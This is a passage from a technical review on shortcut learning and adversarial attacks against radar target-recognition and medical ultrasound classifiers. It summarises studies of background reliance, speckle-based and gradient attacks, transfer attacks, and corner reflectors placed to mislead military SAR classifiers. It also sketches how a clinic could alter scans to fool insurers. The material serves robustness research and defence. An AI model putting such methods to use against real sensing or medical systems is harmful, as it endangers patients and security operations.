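*ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) tested simple classifiers on MSTAR and on a British set of radar images. Recognition rates fell on both datasets when the vehicles were separated from their shadows and from the background clutter (the echoes from the ground and vegetation around them). This drop only suggests that the classifiers relied on the background, because a shadow is real evidence of a vehicle's shape. The paper advised measuring vehicles at different locations so that the clutter in the training and test data would not match. Shaya reports that a 2005 study by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several methods scored highly on MSTAR by using identical clutter in the training and test images.

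MSTAR remained the standard benchmark anyway. Because some methods could classify its images even with the vehicles hidden, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) offered an alternative in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, using radar images of 1.7-metre model tanks on a turntable. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, still listed MSTAR's matching backgrounds as a major flaw. They also found that researchers cropped the images to different sizes, from 64 to 128 pixels across, so published accuracies were based on images with different amounts of background. Methods that used the full image tended to score higher, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf could not establish whether the background was the reason.

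One way to test whether a network relies on clutter is to hide the clutter. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out parts of the MSTAR test images for a network that scored 98% on whole images. Its accuracy was 65% with the shadow hidden, 33% with the clutter hidden and 27% with the vehicle hidden. Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. With only the clutter visible, the network still recognised 70% of the images of one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR70.

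These figures probably overstate the reliance on clutter, because the network was not trained on images with large black areas. It also correctly labelled 97% of the clutter-only images of the ZIL, a truck, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may have been its default output when the classification was uncertain. They propose filling the hidden areas with values that resemble clutter. Replacing one image's clutter with another's also avoids the black areas, and Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when Geng and colleagues did this.

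### Dividing the credit between vehicle and grass

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the reliance with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a joint result among the participants. Here the participants are the clutter $C$, the target vehicle $T$ and its shadow $S$, and the result $v$ is the network's score for the correct class. The credit for clutter is the average change in score when it joins the other regions, over every order in which the three can appear:

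$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[v(C) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[v(CT) - v(T)] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[v(CS) - v(S)] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[v(CTS) - v(TS)].$$

Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest share for clutter and was also the most accurate on the test set. These shares depend somewhat on the researchers' choice to fill missing regions with weak random values.

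Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. In the training set, the class averages ranged from 9.3 decibels for the BTR70 to 16.7 for the ZSU-234, an anti-aircraft vehicle. Each class average in the test set was within 0.7 decibels of its training value. Speckle barely hides a difference as large as the one between these two vehicles, because it averages out over a large area. The mean of 1,000 independent amplitude values from uniform grass has an error of about 1.6%, or 0.14 decibels.

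Matching ratios do not prove a shortcut, however. A vehicle that reflects strongly has a high ratio on any grass, so the ratio is partly a property of the vehicle. The better evidence comes from an intervention. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in the training images so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every class, while the texture stayed the same:

| Network | Credit to clutter, original | Credit to clutter, rescaled | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, rescaled |
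|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 6.6% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 11.2% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 24.2% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.3% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 45.3% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

Brightness explains most of A-ConvNet's reliance on clutter but very little of ResNet50's. The larger networks could apparently still use the clutter's texture, which may differ between classes because the grass varied in height, density and moisture. Li and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater capacity to memorise. They also pretrained the largest networks on photographs, which may also have contributed, although they report that pretraining reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter.

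### Taking the vehicle out of the picture

Shaya tested whether the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset, with its five kinds of scene, had removed the problem. Each experiment trained and tested a network on the same kind of input, so the blacked-out areas were familiar. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, and the accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
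|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background test, Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and accuracy was 73.3%. Hiding only 64 by 64 pixels gave nearly the same accuracy, 74.9%, so the useful information was not concentrated beside the vehicle. The network is therefore unlikely to have depended mainly on multipath echoes, which bounce between a vehicle and the ground and appear near the vehicle in the image. It is also unlikely to have depended on overall brightness, because Shaya rescaled each image using only its visible pixels. The network most likely relied on the texture of the ground.

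Vehicles are always centred in MSTAR images but not in ATRNet-STAR images, where the black square therefore moves with the vehicle. If vans tended to appear left of centre and lorries right of centre, a network could infer the class from the position of the square. Shaya therefore trained a network on the outline of the square alone. It reached 5.2%, about twice the rate of guessing but far below 63.3%, so the background pixels must supply most of the information. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so it did not reveal the vehicle's length.

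Shadows may still leak information about the vehicle into the background. A van 2 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long when the radar looks down at 15 degrees. If the pixels are no larger than the dataset's resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, the 80-pixel square reaches at most 6 metres from the vehicle's centre, so the end of that shadow would stay visible. Shadows should help in new scenes too, at least on open ground, but accuracy from the background fell from 75.6% on held-out images of the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones, so most of what the network had learned was specific to the training scenes.

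The background-only scores show how much class information the surroundings contain, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it. The comparison in new scenes is better evidence that it does, because removing most of the background from both training and test images raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in factories, city streets and woodland. This supports what the dataset's makers suspected, that the background misleads networks when the scene changes.

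Even so, the network trained on vehicles alone fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. The background shortcut therefore explains only a small part of the loss, unless much of that shortcut remained in the "vehicle only" images. This is possible because the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the visible square. The rest is ground, which in the new scenes may contain walls, trees or other bright objects. The training scenes also had little variety, since the images on bare soil covered only 11 of the 40 vehicle types.

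Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two networks did worse on MSTAR itself as the images included more background, and inferred that background features cannot help recognition. Shaya's results contradict that inference, since accuracy was 73.3% with the background alone and slightly higher with whole images than with vehicles alone. The two networks may have fitted details of the training backgrounds that did not recur in the test set.

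### A foundation model trained on radar

Pretraining on radar images does not seem to help a network attend to vehicles. SARATR-X is a foundation model trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. Shaya found that, with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was still 79.2% accurate on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for the network pretrained on photographs. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so the standard benchmark does not show this difference.

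In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone. Removing the background raised its accuracy by 9.3 points, slightly more than the other network's 8, which is consistent with a stronger reliance on the background. Its lower accuracy than the other network in those scenes is weaker evidence of this reliance, because the official ATRNet-STAR benchmark ranks SARATR-X's type of network higher.

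Shaya's explanation is that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to model terrain texture, which separates the classes within one collection but not across scenes. Shaya did not test this explanation. The comparison also covers only one radar foundation model and one fine-tuning method, on images enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels.

### Marks, scanners and hospitals in ultrasound

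The background of an ultrasound image includes surrounding tissue, on-screen text, and features specific to the scanner and the hospital. Wang obtained better results with cropped breast images, which suggests that this background can mislead a classifier.

The clearest evidence concerns the calipers, small crosses that sonographers place at the ends of whatever they are measuring, and the text labels they often add. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a network to outline organs in 3,775 images from late pregnancy, then erased these marks from the test images and filled in the gaps. The mean Dice score fell from 77.0 to 70.9 out of 100 for the fetal head, and from 93.8 to 91.8 for the thigh bone.

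Filling in the marks could have disturbed the images, so Lin and colleagues also used 110 screen recordings in which a sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks. Freezing the picture kept the speckle and sensor noise the same before and after marking. For the mother's cervix, the network's outlines before and after marking had a Dice overlap of only 82.4. When the network was trained on images without marks, the overlap was 97.0. The shortcut matters most during a live scan, when software should find the organ before anyone has marked it.

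Scanner traces are harder to assess, because being able to identify the scanner or hospital from a network's features does not show that its diagnoses depend on that information (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026). *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined both the presence and the use of scanner information in a network that recognises which part of a fetus an image shows. A new output layer identified the scanner from the network's frozen features with 76.8% accuracy. But its weights were almost unrelated to those of the original output layer, which suggests that the network made little use of the scanner information.

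The researchers then deliberately created a shortcut by discarding images until each body part came mostly from one scanner. For the thigh bone, for example, they kept 700 images from one machine and 150 from each of two others. The two sets of weights became more alike, as they would if the network had begun to use the scanner. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, so the experiment doesn't show that this change did any harm. The method also compares only the last layer, and a network could combine scanner traces with anatomy in an earlier one.

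Hospital practice may affect heart scans more than the make of the scanner does. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* found that a scan's dataset was easier to identify than the scanner's maker, and that differences between makers largely followed differences between datasets. But makers' names were available for only three datasets.

The closest evidence for noise as a shortcut comes from photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound that a probe records. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four machines of the same model and found differences in the strength of their sensor noise, in ring-shaped interference and in streaks from faulty sensors. Sensor noise varies randomly from sample to sample, but its strength and structure can stay steady enough to identify a machine.

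Bender and colleagues corrected many of these differences, but a network could still tell two of the machines apart perfectly in images of 295 people's calves. They then trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries and varied how strongly the disease was linked to the machine. In one setting, assuming equal numbers of patients and healthy people, one machine would have imaged three quarters of the patients and a quarter of the healthy people. The network trained in that setting did well only on test data with a similar or stronger link, and its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened or reversed. Some bias appeared even with a split of about 63 to 37. Networks trained without the link performed consistently on all the test sets.

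The machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was about 0.77, and this probably made the classifier more likely to learn the shortcut. Bender and colleagues caution that the two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, so some of the traces may come from the version rather than the individual machine. Photoacoustic images also depend on the absorption of light, so the result does not transfer directly to B-mode images. Stenhede and Ranjbar found that fine texture in B-mode images does vary with the scanner's manufacturer, but nobody seems to have isolated scanner-specific speckle as a shortcut in ordinary ultrasound.

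### When context is legitimate evidence

One can object that context is evidence, and that people use it all the time. A bright object in the middle of the sea is more likely to be a ship than a lorry. If the object's own appearance $v$ and its background $b$ are independent within each class, the odds of class $A$ against class $B$ are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \cdot \frac{P(v \mid A)}{P(v \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(b \mid A)}{P(b \mid B)}.$$

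Ignoring the last factor would waste information, provided that it is the same in use as in the training data.

That condition holds when physics connects the context to the object, as it does for the bright strip behind a cyst or the radar shadow of a vehicle. Belloni and colleagues point out that multipath echoes can also reveal a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, so erasing everything outside its outline may discard real evidence. But the grass in MSTAR goes with a class only because of where people parked the vehicles. If a tank moves to another field, the last factor gives wrong odds with the same confidence as before. The fall from 75.6% to 6.9% on ATRNet-STAR backgrounds shows how badly such a link can fail.

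Hospital images are a harder case because the link between scanner and disease can be real. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a collection of breast X-rays in which 64.4% of the exams from one scanner model showed cancer, against 29.8% from another. A program that recognised the scanner would make better predictions within that collection. But a doctor at a specialist clinic already knows that many of its patients have cancer, and would count that fact twice by combining it with the program's answer. If the clinic bought a new scanner, the program's estimates could change even though the patients were the same. Giving the program the clinic's cancer rate as a separate input would let staff see the assumption and correct it.

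## Errors caused on purpose in ultrasound and radar classifiers

Nobody plans the errors that come from sensor noise or from a background shortcut. An adversarial error is a wrong output caused by a disturbance that someone chose because it makes the classifier fail. If $s$ is the patient or scene, $y$ the correct label and $n$ the disturbance, the attacker looks for

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n \in A} L(s, n, y),$$

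where $L$ is the penalty used in training and $A$ is the set of disturbances that the attacker can produce. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, while an attack adjusts the input to raise it.

Whether an error is adversarial or noise-induced depends on how the disturbance was selected, not on its size or appearance. Suppose one random speckle pattern in a hundred makes a classifier mislabel a certain lump. If a patient's scan happens to contain such a pattern, the error is noise-induced. Someone who tried 500 random patterns and kept the most damaging one would have a 99% chance of causing the same error, and that error would be adversarial even if the two patterns were identical.

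Hostile intent doesn't determine whether an error is adversarial or noise-induced. An operator who jams a radar with random signal is hostile, but the resulting errors are noise-induced because the operator did not choose the signal for its effect on a classifier, and it would hinder a human analyst just as much. Byra and colleagues produced adversarial errors without meaning harm, by picking the worst display setting for each breast scan.

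### What an attacker knows, and where the attack happens

An attacker with full knowledge of a network can carry out a white-box attack. The network's parameters reveal the gradient, which states how quickly the penalty rises as each pixel gets brighter. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ a small change to that pixel, the penalty rises by about

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest possible rise is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Because an image has thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

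In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the classifier's parameters. The attacker can submit many altered images and observe the outputs, or can use a transfer attack, which means attacking a stand-in network, called a surrogate, and hoping the same disturbance also works on the real one. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, consider transfer attacks the realistic threat to military radar, because outsiders can neither inspect such a system nor query it.

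Attacks also differ in where they take place. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change the pixels of a finished image, from physical attacks, which still work after the victim's sensor has formed the image. A digital attack requires access to the file or the classifier's input, but a physical attack on radar requires only access to the scene, where someone might place an object or a transmitter that sends false echoes. In ultrasound the scene is a patient's body, so the stored image is the more practical target.

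### Chosen speckle in thyroid scans

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a U-Net that outlines nodules, or lumps, in the thyroid. The scans came from one centre and showed 192 nodules in 167 patients. Each patient's images were in only one of the training, validation and test sets. For each of the 31 test nodules, the attacker could submit up to 500 altered versions of one frame and saw only the outlines the network returned.

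The more damaging attack multiplied the image by smoothed, speckle-like noise, concentrated near the edge of the network's nodule outline. The attack tried different versions of this noise and kept the one that lowered the Dice score most. The mean score fell from 0.76 to 0.47, although the altered images kept a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The drop for individual nodules ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The network missed parts of nodules and marked healthy tissue as nodule.

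The other attack worked on spatial frequencies, treating each image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to narrow ones that carry the finest detail. It disturbed the phase of the waves in between, which carry much of the tissue's texture. This lowered the Dice score to 0.65 and changed the images more noticeably, with a structural similarity of 0.82.

Dietrich and McShannon then tested three defences that leave the network itself unchanged. Denoising applies a slight blur and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Random preprocessing averages the network's output over five randomly resized and blurred copies of the image. The random ensemble also uses five altered copies, but gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority. These are the mean Dice scores:

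| Defence | No attack | Speckle-like attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Random ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Denoising recovered about 36% of the performance lost to the speckle-like attack, and the other two defences recovered 28% to 29%. No defence produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive because, with only 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains as small as those observed.

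Denoising raised recall (the share of the nodule's pixels that the network marked) from 0.68 to 0.75 under the frequency attack. But on unattacked images, it also raised recall, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the nodule) from 0.81 to 0.76. Denoising therefore seems to make the network draw larger outlines in general, and much of the apparent recovery may not come from removing the attack.

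The attack was easier than it would be in most real situations, because the search compared each returned outline with the radiologist's correct one, which an outsider would not normally have. However, the researchers created the altered images against the unprotected network and only then applied each defence. An attacker who searched with the defence in place would probably do more damage. The study also tested only one network, and no doctors judged whether the changes were visible.

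Dietrich and McShannon also report no scores for the same kind of speckle-like noise drawn at random, so it is unclear how much of the loss of 0.29 came from selecting the noise and how much random noise would have caused anyway. They tried a generic attack that alters one pixel at a time, and it lowered the Dice score by only 0.01. They take this as a sign that attacks designed for ultrasound are more effective, but the generic attack may have failed mainly because it changed the image so little. Its 500 queries were enough to test fewer than 1% of the 65,536 pixels, and the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 0.29, compared with 5.9 for the speckle-like attack.

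### Pixel attacks on radar classifiers, and why speckle hinders transfer

Classifiers trained on MSTAR are also easy to mislead when the attacker has full knowledge of them. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked eight networks that scored between 96% and 99.7% on clean images. Their method warps the image slightly and allows more distortion in the background than in the vehicle. On average, it turned 78.6% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 70% to 74% for eight earlier attacks.

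Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this vulnerability to the networks' reliance on the background, which fits the earlier evidence about the grass in MSTAR images. But attack success generally rose when they allowed larger shifts of the vehicle as well, so the background is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Defences helped only partly. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, lowered the success of the warping attack on one network from 81.7% to 63.0%. JPEG compression lowered it only to 78.6%. Compression worked much better against PGD, a standard attack that makes small changes to the pixels, cutting its success from 79.1% to 46.2%. Compression discards fine detail, which is where such pixel changes tend to be, but it leaves a smooth warp almost intact.

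Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MI-FGSM, an attack that follows the gradient in several steps, misled a ResNet on 75% of MSTAR images. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, report a 100% success rate for the same attack against two ResNets, also on MSTAR images. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups allowed different amounts of change to each pixel.

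A disturbance is much less effective on networks that the attacker did not use to create it. Disturbances that Wan and colleagues created with ResNet50 misled that network every time, but they misled nine other networks only 13% of the time on average. For disturbances created with VGGNet16, the average was 46%.

Wan and colleagues give speckle as one reason why attacks transfer poorly between networks. Speckle adds many fine features to an image, and these are less stable than the features of the vehicle. Two networks trained on the same images may fit the speckle differently. In that case, an attack that exploits one network's response to speckle has little effect on the other, even though both recognise the vehicles equally well.

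To improve transfer, Wan and colleagues varied the speckle during the search. At random steps, the program filtered the speckle out of the image and multiplied the result by new random speckle, so that the search would keep only a disturbance that worked with many different speckle patterns. Transfer from ResNet50 rose to 32% on average and transfer from VGGNet16 to 63%. They also improved the way the search follows the gradient, so the new speckle may account for only part of the gain.

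Attacking several networks at once helped more. With nine networks as surrogates, the method misled the tenth on 62% to 92% of images, depending on which network was left out. But the surrogates had learned from the same training images as the target, and a real attacker would rarely have those. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested an attacker who had only simulated radar images. For the same permitted change to the image, the best average success rate against eleven networks fell from about 80% to 40%. Their method for choosing a better surrogate narrowed this gap but did not close it.

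### Why a pixel change may be physically impossible

All these attacks change a finished image, and real objects on the ground could not produce many of the changes. The radar blurs an object's echo over several pixels and adds fainter side lobes around it (Peng et al., 2022), so a pattern that alternates between bright and dark from one pixel to the next may be impossible to produce with any arrangement of objects. Changes in the radar shadow behind a vehicle are also hard to reproduce, because the pulse never reaches the ground there and a reflector on it would return no echo.

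Interference between echoes also makes it hard for an attacker to control a pixel's brightness. If a patch of ground returns an amplitude of 1 and a small reflector adds an echo of 0.2, the pixel can have any amplitude between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the phases of the two echoes. A shift of a few millimetres, or a slightly different flight path, can make a reflector meant to brighten the pixel darken it instead. An attacker would have to know the position of every scatterer in the patch and the aircraft's route to within millimetres to produce a small, exact change.

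A strong reflector largely avoids this difficulty. If its amplitude is 10, the same pixel always ends up between 9 and 11. Researchers studying physical attacks have therefore turned from many faint changes to a few bright points. In 2022 simulations by Peng and colleagues, one, two and three such points misled eight networks on an average of 53.7%, 77.1% and 87.2% of images.

The same study found that training a network on pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against added reflectors. Training on simulated reflectors raised one network's accuracy under the reflector attack by more than 40 points on average.

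Other proposals change the vehicle itself. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) uses a program called RaySAR to alter how strongly the surfaces of a simulated target scatter the radar wave. Lemeire and colleagues object that this program needs material data that is scarcely available. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out warping physically "remains challenging", but suggest that a transmitter sending false echoes might eventually do it.

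### Reflectors in a simulated scene

Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, but those by Lemeire and colleagues did not. They simulated corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar wave back towards its source over a wide range of directions. With four reflectors facing different ways, at least one is visible from any side. They used a computer search to choose the reflectors' positions and orientations for each type of MSTAR vehicle, with full knowledge of the network under attack.

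The four reflectors misled A-ConvNet on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly without them, averaged over the vehicle types. With eight reflectors the rate rose to 82.2%, and with three it fell to 40.7%. A single reflector reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the viewing direction exactly, but Lemeire and colleagues measured this on the same images they had used to place it. Reflectors at the positions found for A-ConvNet also misled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, but positions found for other networks generally transferred less well.

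Lemeire and colleagues also placed the four reflectors at random, still facing four different ways, to test whether any four bright objects would mislead the network. The success rate fell to 7.4%. This supports defining an adversarial error by selection, because the same objects in the same scene rarely misled the network when nobody had chosen their positions for that purpose.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of position because the random settings also included the tilt, and a badly tilted reflector looks dim. When the researchers fixed every reflector at a standard orientation and let the search choose little more than the positions, the rate was 59.8%. They did not test random positions with that same orientation.

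These results all come from adding simulated reflectors to real MSTAR images. The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, as well as cases where the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector 30 centimetres across would look. The reflectors must also be placed precisely, and their positions are no longer the best ones if the vehicle moves relative to its background. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system and that every evaluation in the field relies on simulation.

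Researchers have physically tested attacks on other kinds of radar. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied the short-range imaging used to screen airport passengers and measured both clean and attack signals. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes attacks on car radars in which researchers used off-the-shelf equipment in real surroundings to add false objects or remove real ones. Some of the other attacks it covers have worked only in the laboratory. Most of this research aims to corrupt the radar's measurements, and classifier errors would be a by-product. It shows that false radar signals are feasible at short range, but provides little evidence about misleading a classifier of satellite images.

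### Who would have a reason to do it

In medicine, the most plausible motive is money. A dishonest clinic could make a harmless lump look dangerous to an insurer's software to bill for a procedure. The clinic would control the image and know the correct outline, so Dietrich and McShannon's assumption about the attacker would be more realistic in this case. They list two possible points of access: cloud services that accept uploaded scans, and AI tools connected to a hospital's image archive. Limiting the number of queries would make the attacker's search harder.

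Dietrich and McShannon describe no real attack, and there seems to be no documented case in ultrasound. Someone with access to a hospital's files could also do harm more simply, for example by swapping two patients' scans or editing a report.

The motives are more obvious in radar. An army wants to hide its vehicles, and smugglers, pirates and illegal fishers have a reason to evade the authorities who use SAR to watch for them. Lemeire and colleagues add that SAR images are hard for people to read. Users may therefore depend on software, and an attacker has less need to keep the disturbance subtle.

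The research organisation RAND concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the United States Department of Defense than academic research implies. These attacks require extensive knowledge of the system, and cheaper, more effective alternatives often exist. For a vehicle, these could include parking under a roof or setting out decoys. RAND also notes that combining several types of sensor reduces the risk further, since reflectors arranged to mislead a radar classifier would not hide a tank from an ordinary camera.

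No public evidence shows that anyone has used an adversarial attack against a SAR classifier in the field. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such attempts secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none has taken place.

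## What separates a noise-induced error from an adversarial one

Anyone investigating a classifier's error has to work out whether somebody chose the disturbance, and the image may not help. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that random noise and deliberate attacks lead to the same region of misclassified images, which noise reaches by chance and an attacker finds by searching. Their argument concerned photographs with simple added noise and needs several changes before it applies to speckle.

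### How far away the nearest error lies

An image with $n$ pixels is a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's value. Ford and colleagues call the set of points that a classifier gets wrong its error set. Random noise turns one image into a cloud of possible images, and the error rate under noise is the share of this cloud that falls inside the error set, whereas an attacker needs only the point in the set nearest to the original image.

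Suppose that the edge of the error set is flat, like a wall, at a distance $b$ from the clean image. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points straight at the wall. The noise adds $\sigma z_i$ to pixel $i$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Only the part of the noise along $v$ brings the image closer to the wall, and that part is

$$\sigma\,(v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + \dots + v_n z_n).$$

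A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ however many pixels there are. The noisy image therefore crosses the wall with probability

$$\mu = \Phi(-b/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$b = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

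If a classifier has a 1% error rate on a 128 by 128 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$. A typical noisy image is much further away, at $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times 128 = 12.8$, but nearly all of that distance is parallel to the decision boundary and does not affect the classification. An attacker who spreads the 0.23 change evenly over the image changes each pixel by less than half a grey level out of 255, whereas the noise changes a typical pixel by about 26 levels.

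A larger image would increase this difference, because each added pixel lengthens the noise vector while the distance to the decision boundary stays at 0.23. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found the same effect in linear classifiers, which resist random noise better than adversarial attacks by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions.

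Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used the PGD attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. A network trained on attacked images deviated most, with its nearest errors farther from the test images than the formula predicts.

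The formula is less accurate for single images. At $\sigma = 0.08$, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image with this label is at a distance of 0.25 from the photograph, and the search found one at 0.19. But a different search found an image labelled "indri" at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, 38% of the noisy versions would be wrong, so either "indri" was a very common answer under noise or the boundary bends sharply near this photograph.

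### Where random testing stops helping

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, drew a warning from much the same geometry. For a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ and random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$, they proved that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

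In the 128 by 128 example, where the noise is 55 times as long as the shortest attack, this limit is 3.3%, which is consistent with the error rate of 1%. If the noise is only ten times as long as the attack, the limit drops below one in $10^{36}$. A tester who adds noise at that level will almost certainly never see an error, even though the nearest error is as close as before.

Trained networks showed the same pattern, though less extremely. Sutton and colleagues successfully attacked a ResNet50 network on 94.2% of ImageNet photographs. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those photographs, up to ten times as large as its smallest successful attack, and the network misclassified only 2.5% of the photographs even once. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the figure was about 41%. If the decision boundaries were flat, it would be at most about one image in 5,000, so either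 the boundaries curve around many of these images or the attack often failed to find the smallest change that causes an error.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) gave an early reply to the idea of a common cause in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but their common perturbations include changes such as shifting an image or reducing its contrast, which the half-space formula does not cover. Ford and colleagues found that training on attacked images lowered accuracy under severe loss of contrast from about 86% to 55%. They also found an exception for random noise. On handwritten digits, a network trained against attacks correctly classified 78% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. The network trained against attacks had apparently learned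 to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which blocks small changes but makes the boundary far from flat.

More recent evidence suggests that the connection works mainly in one direction. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks on seven datasets. Training against attacks usually reduced errors under random noise as well, but training for random noise did not protect networks equally well against attacks. The formula suggests why. With $\sigma = 0.1$, increasing the distance to the decision boundary from 0.23 to 0.47 cuts the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Further noise tests would then reveal almost no errors to correct, yet an attacker could still cause an error by changing each pixel by less than one grey level.

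### What changes when the noise is speckle

The half-space formula requires noise that is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, but speckle in a displayed image is neither. Averaging over many pixels brings it closer to Gaussian, but the match remains poor for the rare events that matter here. For the average of 16 independent single-look intensities, under a normal distribution, 1% of the results would fall more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 1% would fall that far below it. The true shares are 1.9% and 0.16%.

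Before detection, however, fully developed speckle is Gaussian, so another result from Ford and colleagues is more useful for radar and ultrasound than for photographs. They use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if the error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. For photographs, this bound applies only to the noisy copies and not to the clean original. Coherent images always contain speckle, so the bound applies to the recorded images themselves.

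In the earlier example of dark and bright patches, the program answers "bright" when the average intensity of 16 independent pixels exceeds 1.39, and it gets 7.2% of the dark patches wrong. In a dark patch with a mean intensity of 1, each in-phase and quadrature value has a standard deviation of 0.71. According to the theorem, half of the dark patches must lie within a distance of 1.03 of an error.

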